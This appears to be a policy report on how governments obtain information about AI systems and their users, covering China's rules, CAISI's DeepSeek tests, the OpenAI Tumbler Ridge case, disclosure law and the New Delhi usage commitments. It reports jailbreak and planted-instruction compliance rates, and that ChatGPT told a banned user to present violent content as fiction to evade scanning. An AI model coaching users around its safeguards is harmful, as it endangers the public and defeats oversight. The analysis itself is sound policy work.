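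Huawei's experience suggests that the two kinds of test have little in common. TechRepublic's *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Rules* reports that the version of DeepSeek's R1 model Huawei produced to meet those rules scored within 1% of the original on benchmarks of knowledge and mathematical reasoning.

Better evidence on dangerous capabilities has come from outside the filing system. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI published frontier-risk tests of Chinese and foreign models. Elmgren and colleagues report that the lab's methods resembled British and American ones and that it used UK AISI's testing software, but they still consider China's work on such evaluations far less mature.

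### What officials can learn about users

On paper, Chinese officials can obtain a good deal of customer data. Under the Interim Measures, a company that finds a user breaking the law must keep records and report it to the authorities. Companies must also give inspectors the technical and data support they need. The rules forbid companies from unlawfully keeping inputs that could identify a user or passing them to others, but this doesn't prevent officials from making lawful requests for data.

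Two broader laws go further, and neither exempts conversations with a chatbot. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when police or state security bodies collect data to protect national security or investigate crime, though officials must first get approval.

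Under the national standard, companies create records that officials might want. They must scan what users type for illegal or "unhealthy" content, and may suspend people who enter it repeatedly. For models that run on a phone or computer, companies must keep safety logs that can be uploaded or exported. The standard doesn't require companies to send the logs or users' messages to the regulator, and the filing covers the model and the service, not individual customers.

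The 2026 campaign shows that the regulator removes products and content on a large scale, but not how often police or intelligence officers read people's chats in practice. The laws are good evidence that a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse a request, but not of how many requests it gets.

### Testing a rival's models without its help

The American government doesn't receive the Chinese filings, but it can download many of the models. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models alongside several American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best.

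The differences in security were larger. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

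There are reasons to read these figures cautiously. CAISI's tasks include comparing the United States with its competitors, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as a warning against relying on foreign AI. The 94% figure matters less for determined criminals than for ordinary businesses, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The finding on government narratives partly reflects compliance with Chinese law, since a model that contradicted those narratives might fail the tests it needs to pass in China.

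The figures on ability are harder to dismiss, because other researchers can download the same models and repeat the tests. Chinese evaluators can't do this with the leading American models, whose developers keep the weights private. They can test models that are on sale to the public, but only through the public interface and with safeguards on. They can't test models like Mythos 5.1, which are available only to American organisations.

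### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed that a human should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Singer notes. The two governments discussed AI guardrails again at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, this time under President Trump. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that they would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026).

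During President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a separate channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry confirmed both arrangements but said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

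InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

On 10 November, before another meeting between the presidents in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American officials could share a practice, such as how they design a hacking test, without revealing how any American model scored. Neither government has announced an exchange of results.

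The incident channel is unlikely to carry test results either, and it depends on what companies report to their own governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major developers to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. California already requires such reports, but the US federal early-warning system is still only a plan.

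Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which gives both governments a reason not to share their best test results.

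## OpenAI, Canada and the records of individual users

Chinese law makes it hard for a company to refuse when police or intelligence officers ask for a customer's conversations. In Canada in 2026, by contrast, ministers were angry that OpenAI had not told the police about a ChatGPT user it had banned over violent content eight months before she killed eight people. The company then made several promises to the Canadian government. Some of them concern identifiable customers, whom the White House and Chinese pledges mention only in commitments to protect them.

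### From a banned account to a ministerial summons

OpenAI's automated system flagged the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to report her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report her, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, according to a letter from its vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O’Leary, 2026). Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that some employees had wanted managers to alert the police.

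The user, who was 18, opened a second account. On 10 February 2026, in the small town of Tumbler Ridge in northern British Columbia, she killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself. OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and O'Leary wrote that the company then shared it with the police.

*AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon called the team in to explain when OpenAI escalates a threat. They met on 24 February. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that ministers left disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", and that Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened new legislation unless the company quickly changed its approach. O'Leary sent her letter two days after the meeting. Solomon replied that he had "not yet seen a detailed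 plan", and on 4 March he spoke by video to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Altman accepted the minister's list that day, just over a week after the Ottawa meeting. Canada had already failed twice to pass an online harms act, so a voluntary agreement was a much quicker way to get commitments from the company.

### What Solomon announced and what OpenAI confirmed

Ernst quotes most of the minister's statement in *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*. The table compares the statement with OpenAI's earlier written promises.

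| Measure | Solomon's statement, 4 March | O'Leary's letter, 26 February |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with police | A direct point of contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) | Direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement |
| Users in distress | Safety protocols that direct them to local support | Local helplines when OpenAI knows the user's location |
| Old cases | A review of previously flagged cases under the new standards, with any missed threats reported to the RCMP | No mention |
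| Canadian experts | OpenAI will assess how to include experts on privacy, mental health and policing in reviews of high-risk cases | OpenAI will work with the government and experts on its criteria for referring users to police |
| Repeat offenders | A full report on new systems for finding high-risk offenders and repeat violators | Better detection, but no mention of a report |
| Outside examination | Solomon will ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's model | No mention |

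O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would periodically check the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence, which Solomon's statement leaves out.

The referral criteria probably matter more than most of these measures. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made them "more flexible", because a dangerous person may never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025. She didn't set out the criteria or explain what a referral contains, which could be anything from a name and a short warning to months of conversations.

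BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that Altman's commitments closely matched the letter. The main additions in the call were the review of old cases, the report on repeat offenders, and a possible role for Canadian experts in individual cases.

### The review of old cases

*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon wanted OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year. In his own statement, Solomon didn't specify a period, but he said Altman "confirmed they are undertaking" the review.

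OpenAI was less definite. When BetaKit asked about the call, a spokesperson mentioned stronger referral criteria and better attention to local context, but didn't specifically confirm the review. In April the company listed its improvements again, in a statement included in Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, and still didn't mention the review. The only evidence for the review comes from the minister, though OpenAI has not denied agreeing to it, and Altman may have accepted something on the call that his company preferred not to publicize.

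O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago", but didn't say when the more flexible criteria took effect. If they were in force before 10 February, applying them to old bans would have turned up the June 2025 account, and the police might have heard about the user before the attack. Nobody knows what the police would have done. Still, a company that decides its old threshold was too high has good reason to recheck the cases it judged under it.

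OpenAI could show that it has done the review by publishing aggregated figures on how many cases it reopened and how many it referred.

### Police referrals, internal protocols and the shooter's conversations

The dispute involves three kinds of information, which OpenAI has treated very differently.

| Information | Recipient | What had happened by spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about particular users | The RCMP and other police | OpenAI had promised to use broader criteria and direct contacts |
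| Internal protocols | The Canadian AI Safety Institute | Solomon said the institute had access to all of them |
| The shooter's conversations | Canadian ministers | OpenAI had not provided them as of early March |

It isn't clear how much of the conversations the police received. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI shared the second account with law enforcement, which could mean the account's details, its contents or both.

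The Canadian AI Safety Institute's task changed somewhat between announcements. In March, Solomon planned to have it examine OpenAI's "model". In April, he said it had gained access to all of the company's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Officials can judge from the protocols whether the rules for reporting a user are sensible, but they need access to the model to find out how ChatGPT answers a violent user. The institute does not appear to have published any findings.

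Solomon gave this update while discussing the government's promised online harms bill. He promised "accountability" but did not directly say whether the bill would cover chatbots.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner has had much more trouble getting information from OpenAI. In February, the commissioner asked the company for its policies, its practices and its applications' "specific interactions" with the shooter, but OpenAI did not comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the material, and the company challenged that order in the province's Supreme Court, according to CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The investigation concerns how ChatGPT uses personal information in its answers, including whether those answers could influence a person's behaviour.

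OpenAI can't easily argue that it is outside Canadian privacy law. In May 2026 federal and provincial regulators found that the law covers a company with Canadian users even without a physical presence there, according to Mondaq's *Actionable Privacy Practice Takeaways From The Joint Investigation Of OpenAI*. The company may have narrower objections, since the order covers more than one user's chats. But by Solomon's account, OpenAI opened its protocols to government experts about five weeks after Altman's call, while the commissioner was still trying to get what they had requested in February.

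The public learned what was in the conversations in September, when Mother Jones published an article by Mark Follman, who had reviewed large parts of both accounts' histories. Follman was still waiting for OpenAI to tell him whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

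### The lawsuits and the sealed conversations

In July, British Columbia was preparing to sue OpenAI, which victims' families were already suing in California, according to Digital Journal's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (2026). Lawyers announced 30 more lawsuits in early September. Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation.

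On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked a federal judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. They argued, among other things, that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers conversations with a chatbot as it covers books and video games, and that they had no duty to warn the police (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought the user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist, because ChatGPT played a therapist's role for some users. California courts have held since the *Tarasoff* case in 1976 that therapists may have to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

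Another weakness of Stacey's comparison is that California's statute on therapists covers serious threats against a "reasonably identifiable victim". Mother Jones reported that OpenAI banned the first account over a discussion of attacking a famous shopping mall, so a therapist who heard the same thing might not have known whom to warn. But the plaintiffs are asking why OpenAI didn't call the police, who could have investigated without a victim's name. If the plaintiffs win, American AI companies may have a legal duty to make some of the referrals that OpenAI now makes voluntarily.

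OpenAI also wanted the court to keep thousands of the shooter's messages sealed. It cited the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and an American statute on stored communications. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three reasons on 3 December. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that, in more than a month, no person or organization in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. The province, one of the plaintiffs, opposed sealing.

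Corley allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of practical advice on making weapons. The parties had to file nearly full versions of the lawsuits by 8 December. The complete conversations will take longer because the two sides had seven days to discuss what to remove and then another 14 to file a joint request, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

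A company normally has good reason to keep what its customers type private. In this case, though, the user was dead, much of the material was already public, and the conversations could damage OpenAI's defence. OpenAI may have worried about setting a precedent for living users, but its own legal interest was probably at least as important.

The court's order makes the records public, including to regulators who couldn't get them from the company. British Columbia's privacy commissioner may read conversations in a California court file before winning the case over its own order.

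### Disclosure without a warrant

When OpenAI refers a user to the police, it volunteers that user's information without a court order. American and Canadian law both allow this in some circumstances, but neither generally requires it for threats of violence.

The main American statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. With listed exceptions, it forbids companies that provide certain communication and computing services to the public from voluntarily disclosing the contents of customers' messages. Canada's main federal law is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA).

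| | Stored Communications Act | PIPEDA |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | The company may tell a government agency if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | The company may tell someone who needs the information because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security |
| Suspected crimes | The company may tell police about material it came across inadvertently | The company may tell a government institution if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a past, present or imminent breach of the law |
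| Telling the user | No duty after an emergency disclosure | The company must write to the user without delay after an emergency disclosure |

PIPEDA's notice rule would be awkward in a case like this one, because the company would have to tell a potential attacker that it had contacted the police. The company would probably prefer the exception for suspected crimes, which doesn't require notice. The American exception for crimes is less useful because it covers only content that a company comes across inadvertently, not violent content that it deliberately scans for.

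The American Act also defines a government agency as a US federal, state or local agency. If the Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI might have to send an urgent warning to the RCMP through the FBI, or argue that the user consented to disclosure by accepting its terms. A direct contact at the RCMP speeds up a referral but doesn't solve this problem.

Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT at all, or to messages from an account the user opened after a ban. She was deciding whether to seal court records, so another court could still apply the Act to chatbots if a company argued the point better. That would be difficult to argue, because Congress was thinking of companies that carry or store people's messages, and ChatGPT writes half of the conversation. If the Act doesn't apply, companies may volunteer conversations to the police more freely, and users lose an important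 federal protection.

The emergency exceptions are hard to apply to the review of old cases, because a company would struggle to argue that a conversation from eight months ago requires disclosure "without delay" unless it had new evidence that the user was dangerous. This may be one reason OpenAI was reluctant to confirm the review, though the company hasn't said so.

These PIPEDA exceptions let a company respond to a lawful police request, but they give police no new power to demand information. In *R v Spencer* (2014), Canada's Supreme Court held that police needed legal authority, such as a warrant, before asking an internet provider who was behind an online account.

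### When a company's scanning becomes a search by the state

The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and the American Fourth Amendment protect people against unreasonable searches by the state. These protections usually do not apply when a company scans conversations to protect its own service, but they do apply if the company is acting for the government.

To decide whether someone carried out a search as an agent of the state, Canadian courts ask whether the search would have happened in the same way without the state's involvement. The Supreme Court used this test in *R v M (MR)* (1998), a case in which a school vice-principal searched a student while a police officer watched. It decided that the vice-principal was not the officer's agent, because he would have searched the student anyway.

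American courts also consider how strongly the government encouraged the search. In *Skinner v Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court reviewed rules that allowed, but did not compel, railway companies to test staff for drugs. It applied the Fourth Amendment because the government had removed legal barriers to the tests and made clear that it wanted both the tests and access to the results.

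OpenAI's original scan would probably count as private under either approach, since the company flagged and banned the account months before any Canadian minister took an interest. The review of old cases is harder to classify, because Solomon asked for it, wanted the results to go to the RCMP, and made the request while his government was threatening to legislate. If OpenAI would not otherwise have reopened those files, a defendant could argue that the company searched them for the state. If a court agreed, the RCMP might have trouble using the conversations as evidence. But the court might reject the argument, because OpenAI chose its own criteria and had its own reasons to look for dangerous customers.

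In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asked how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". She was surprised that OpenAI had shared information with the government without waiting for a legal demand.

Legislators can reduce the risk by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to search. American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse images they know about, but expressly does not require them to look for such images. Partly for this reason, American courts have generally treated the companies' scanning as private. A law on threats of violence could follow the same model, although a company that wanted to avoid reporting could then stop looking.

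### How many false alarms a good detector produces

Even a very accurate detector is wrong about most of the people it flags if real threats are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users in a year, 100 of them are planning an attack, and the detector catches 99% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It finds 99 people planning attacks but also flags about 100,000 harmless people, so only about one flagged user in 1,000 is a threat.

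If the company reported every flag, police would receive about 274 names a day, nearly all of harmless people. Many would be novelists, people joking with friends, or unhappy people with violent thoughts they would never act on. So human reviewers have to screen out almost all the false alarms and still pass on nearly all the real threats.

The next table compares two hypothetical teams. The strict team refers 90% of the real threats it sees and 1% of the harmless users. The team with looser criteria refers 98% of the threats and 5% of the harmless users.

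| | Real threats | Harmless users | Share who are real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 99 | About 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Referred by the strict team | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Referred by the looser team | 97 | 5,000 | 2% |

The looser team catches eight more attackers but refers 4,000 more harmless people to police, or about 500 for each extra attacker. That may be worth it if a referral leads to a quiet check of police records, but much less so if armed officers visit someone in a mental health crisis. OpenAI's "more flexible" criteria involve a similar tradeoff, and nobody outside the company has the figures to judge it.

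To make half of its referrals correct, the strict team would have to lower its error rate on harmless users from 1% to about 0.09%, or one mistake per 1,100 harmless users. That would be hard for reviewers, who can look at a user's earlier conversations and banned accounts but can't interview the user or find out whether there is a gun in the house.

The workload is manageable by comparison, since reviewing 100,000 flags at ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten full-time staff. But those staff would also read the private conversations of 100,000 people who had done nothing wrong. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that outside contractors review millions of chats without consent.

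In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's automated detector flagged the first account, and a person reviewed the case. The failure was OpenAI's decision not to refer it. A better detector wouldn't have changed that decision, though it might have caught the second account.

### Reporting users or changing the model

The argument for referring users to the police is that a chatbot company may be the only one to know that a person is thinking about killing people, and that a mistaken police check does far less harm than a missed attack. CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, points out that restricting access to chatbots alone wouldn't specify what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour. A clear rule would at least stop each company from privately choosing its own threshold for referral.

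Michael Geist, a law professor at the same university, told BetaKit that lower, mandatory reporting standards could harm privacy. He said people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and he saw no significant difference with a chatbot. Amber Mac, a technology commentator, rejected the comparison because chatbots are "designed to be agreeable and persuasive". She is right that an email service doesn't answer its users, but that difference is a better reason to regulate the chatbot's answers than to report more of its users.

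Follman's reporting supports this view. He found that when the shooter told ChatGPT about the ban, it explained why her first account had been flagged and advised her to present violent content as fiction. It sometimes refused her requests but answered when she changed the wording slightly. A company that relies on scanning to find dangerous users has a serious problem if its own model tells them how to avoid it. Corley also said that a "central issue" in the lawsuits was how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

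Most of the measures Altman accepted concern finding and reporting people. Only the support for users in distress directly affects how ChatGPT replies, and none of the measures requires OpenAI to delay or withdraw a model that responds badly. If American courts accept the company's First Amendment argument, legislators there may also find it harder to regulate what chatbots say.

Governments can test ChatGPT's replies without any customer's records. An evaluator could collect violent requests that ChatGPT refuses, reword each one as fiction, and count how often it then complies. The Canadian AI Safety Institute could run such a test if it had access to the model, but in April Solomon announced access only to OpenAI's protocols.

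## Usage statistics: the New Delhi commitments

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, at least eleven developers promised to publish aggregated usage data. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments had included anything similar.

### What the companies promised

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Hindustan Times' *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, along with the Indian firms BharatGen, Gnani, Sarvam and Soket AI. The consultancy The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) adds Amazon and Cohere. There may be others, but none of the published lists includes xAI or a Chinese developer. (China's government did support the summit's separate declaration, as did 88 other countries and international organisations.)

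Companies promised to publish "statistical insights derived from anonymised, aggregated and taxonomised usage data" by the next AI summit, according to The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026). Business Standard's *Global, Indian firms to work on adoption of AI, says Ashwini Vaishnaw* gives the promise in the same words. "Taxonomised" means sorted into categories, such as tasks or occupations. Companies can publish the figures themselves or contribute them to international efforts. The next summit is in Geneva in 2027, so no company has missed the deadline yet.

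This promise is firmer than the 2023 pledge to "work toward" sharing information because it has a deadline. But the clause leaves the content almost entirely to the companies. It doesn't specify how many categories to use, how often to publish, or whether to give figures for each country. A company could probably keep its promise by publishing the worldwide shares of work and personal use, from which an Indian labour official could learn nothing about India.

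The clause also doesn't require companies to send data to any government. Vaishnaw said the figures would support policy on jobs and skills while protecting privacy, according to Hindustan Times' *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI* (2026). But officials will get the figures from the same publications as everyone else, with no right to the underlying data or a more detailed table.

The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) describes a voluntary system in which organisations disclose how they govern AI and manage its risks. A company could use it to state that it publishes usage statistics, but the system isn't designed to collect them, so it may not help much with usage data.

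Nobody is assigned to check compliance, and the available accounts mention no penalty for breaking the promise. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026) promises regular calls to share knowledge before the next summit, which is useful but isn't an audit. India was willing to use binding rules elsewhere, and that same month it gave online platforms three hours to remove unlawful content after a government or court order, according to Mint's *AI Summit* (2026).

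### Testing in more languages

The companies also promised to evaluate their models in "a subset of languages and cultural contexts" and to work with local organisations on tests for under-represented languages. They choose the tools, benchmarks and systems. As reported, the clause doesn't require them to publish the results or give them to a government, so a company could meet the commitment by testing one model in Hindi and Tamil and keeping the results private.

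The tests may also be poor. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft Research survey which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Translating an English test doesn't solve the problem. Tuberculosis is much more common in India than in most Western countries, for example, so a translated health test might omit questions that Indian patients often ask. Bhatia and colleagues want local experts to help design the tests and companies to publish detailed results periodically. They also object that existing researcher-access schemes let companies choose their own evaluators.

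The Asia Group reports that Anthropic has begun some of this work, developing locally relevant evaluations with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. Anthropic announced the work around the time of the summit, so it probably began before the company signed. The language clause mostly concerns how well models serve their users. A model could pass a test of medical advice in Bengali even if its safeguards against weapons requests worked badly in that language.

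### How conversations become statistics

Anthropic and OpenAI had both published large usage studies before the summit. Anthropic described its system, Clio, in December 2024 and has used it since February 2025 for a series of reports called the Anthropic Economic Index. OpenAI published *How People Use ChatGPT*, written with outside economists, in September 2025. The two methods follow roughly the same steps.

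1. **Sampling.** The company draws a random sample, because labelling every conversation would be expensive. OpenAI's researchers used about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. They left out business accounts, users who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of having their chats used for training, and banned accounts.
2. **Automatic labelling.** A language model reads the sampled material and answers set questions, such as whether the user was working. OpenAI first used software to remove identifying details, and its researchers did not read the messages. Anthropic's model writes a short summary of each conversation, with instructions to leave out anything private.
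3. **Grouping.** The company can match each conversation to an existing list, such as O\*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. Clio can also make its own groups. It converts each summary into a list of numbers so that similar summaries have similar numbers, collects those that are close together, and has a model name each group (for example, "fix errors in spreadsheet formulas").
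4. **Minimum group sizes.** The company drops groups that are too small. When OpenAI's researchers compared ChatGPT use with people's occupations, they could see results only for groups of at least 100 users.
5. **Release.** In Clio, a model checks the group names for private details that the earlier steps missed. The company then decides which figures to publish.

Anthropic tested Clio on nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, and Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. This is reassuring about common topics, but a system can get the overall mix right and still mislabel many of the conversations on a rare topic.

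### How a table can reveal one person

Suppose a company publishes the number of users in two invented towns who asked its chatbot about bankruptcy last year.

| | Teachers | Nurses | Vets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northport | 640 | 410 | 35 | 1,085 |
| Little Marsh | 24 | 31 | 1 | 56 |
| Both towns | 664 | 441 | 36 | 1,141 |

If Little Marsh has only one vet, all the vet's neighbours can now learn that he or she has been asking about bankruptcy.

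A minimum group size of 20 would remove the 1 from the table. But a reader could still work it out by subtracting the teachers and nurses from the town's total (56 − 24 − 31 = 1), or Northport's vets from all the vets (36 − 35 = 1), so the company has to hide other numbers too. The simplest solution is to publish only the bottom row. It shows that 36 vets in the two towns asked about bankruptcy, and nobody can tell whether the vet in Little Marsh was one of them.

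The minimum should apply to people as well as conversations. A single vet who asked about bankruptcy 25 times would pass a minimum of 20 conversations. Clio avoids this by also requiring enough separate accounts, although someone with several would still count more than once.

This protection makes the statistics less useful for small places and unusual jobs. A labour ministry might get good figures on programmers in Bengaluru and none on weavers in a rural district, even if it was more worried about the weavers.

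### What the figures can show about jobs

In the September 2025 edition of its index, Anthropic found that India accounted for 7.2% of Claude use, second to the United States at 21.6%. India's use was low for the size of its working-age population, and more than half of that use involved coding, compared with about a third worldwide. These figures suggest that Claude reached India's software industry well before most other workers.

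Figures from one company are a poor guide to a whole economy, though. Coding made up 36% of the Claude conversations in that edition but only 4.2% of the ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's study. The figures differ partly because Claude is popular with programmers, but also because the companies used different categories and OpenAI left out business accounts. The New Delhi signatories said they wanted to allow "meaningful comparison over time", but didn't agree on common categories, so officials may not be able to combine their figures.

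The statistics also measure tasks, not jobs. They count a biologist's request for help with a program as a programmer's task. If translators start using a chatbot for half their work, the figures won't show whether their employers took on more work, cut their pay or dismissed some of them. A government would need payroll records or surveys to learn that. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, the commitments should produce evidence on AI's effects on jobs and productivity, but usage data can supply only part of it.

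### Why rare misuse disappears

The same methods are bad at showing governments rare but dangerous misuse. Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations in a year, and in 50 of them three people seek help making a pathogen. A company that samples a million conversations has only about a 5% chance of including any of the 50. If it labelled all billion, it would find them, but if the published table included only groups of at least 100 users, it would leave these three people out.

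A company could publish a broader category large enough to pass, such as "questions about biology". Officials would then see a number made up mostly of students' questions and couldn't detect the three people from it.

Anthropic can see more than it publishes. It has used Clio internally to find groups of accounts working together to break its rules, and its safety staff can investigate individual accounts. But a government can't assume that a kind of misuse isn't happening because the published figures leave it out. To learn about dangerous misuse, it would have to test the model, require incident reports, or rely on companies to refer users to the police, as OpenAI has promised to do in Canada.

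### The company chooses the categories

Developers have an interest in how these figures look. A company that sells AI to employers may want to show that its product saves labour, but also to avoid frightening workers and legislators. It can influence the figures without falsifying anything, because many of the categories are matters of judgement.

Anthropic's index, for instance, distinguishes automation, where the user hands a task to Claude, from augmentation, where they work on it together. Suppose people ask a chatbot to write a complete report in 400 of 1,000 conversations, and in 200 of those they then ask for one small change. The company could reasonably count those 200 as automation, which would make the automated share 40%, or as augmentation, which would make it 20%.

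Outsiders can check some of the work. Anthropic lets anyone download the tables behind its index, so economists can repeat the calculations it made from them. OpenAI published the instructions it gave its labelling model and compared the model's labels with people's judgements on a public collection of chats. Other researchers could repeat that comparison or try different instructions on the same chats.

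But they can't draw a new sample from either company's private conversations or sort those conversations into different categories. If an Indian ministry wanted to know how farmers use ChatGPT, and OpenAI had no category for farming, the ministry would have to ask OpenAI to run the analysis again. A national statistics office could solve this by running its own approved questions on the company's computers and taking away only the totals. That would protect users about as well as the present method, while letting someone other than the company choose the questions. The New Delhi commitments don't require anything like it.

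### Publications since the summit and Australia's memorandum

Anthropic published another edition of its index in March 2026, a month after the summit. This is weak evidence that the commitments had any effect, because Anthropic had already been publishing the index for a year. It would be stronger evidence if signatories that had never published such a study did so before the Geneva summit.

A government can also ask a single company directly for usage data. In a 2026 memorandum of understanding, Anthropic agreed to share data from its Economic Index with the Australian government so that officials could follow AI adoption across the economy. None of the New Delhi signatories made such a promise to India by name.

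Anthropic's promise to Australia may not be worth much more in practice. A memorandum of understanding is normally a statement of intent that neither side can enforce in court. Much of the index is already public, so Australia gains only if Anthropic provides figures earlier or in more detail, such as by state or industry. Even detailed adoption figures would be little help in cases like Australia's inquiry into a breach by an OpenAI agent, where investigators need to know what one system did on particular days.

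## The UK privacy regulator and ten AI developers

The New Delhi signatories promised to anonymise their usage statistics. UK law separately limits what companies may do with personal data (information about identifiable people), and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces those limits. The ICO can demand information, order a company to change its practices, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

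On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten developers had "made, or committed to make" changes to how they handle personal data. The developers are Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The announcement mentions no order or fine against any of them.

The accompanying report, *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development*, is mainly about the personal data that developers use to train models. Much of it comes from websites and describes people who may never have used a chatbot. The law that covers this data also governs whether a company may give officials its customers' conversations.

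### How the ICO approached the companies

The ICO had warned developers almost two years earlier. In *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*, Almond (2024) described "a serious lack of transparency" about training data and said the regulator would focus on organisations that weren't doing enough. In 2025 the ICO set up a programme to supervise 11 developers. It chose them based on their likelihood of breaking the rules, their share of the British market, and their use of riskier training data.

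The eleventh was xAI, but the ICO paused its work with the company after opening a formal investigation into its chatbot, Grok. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO is also investigating the company behind the social network X, and that both cases cover Grok's potential to generate harmful sexualised images and videos. xAI's absence from the list is therefore poor evidence that it refused to cooperate.

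DeepSeek's presence is more surprising, because it had signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU's code. It still had reason to deal with the ICO, since British data protection law applies to it regardless. None of the published accounts describes what DeepSeek changed.

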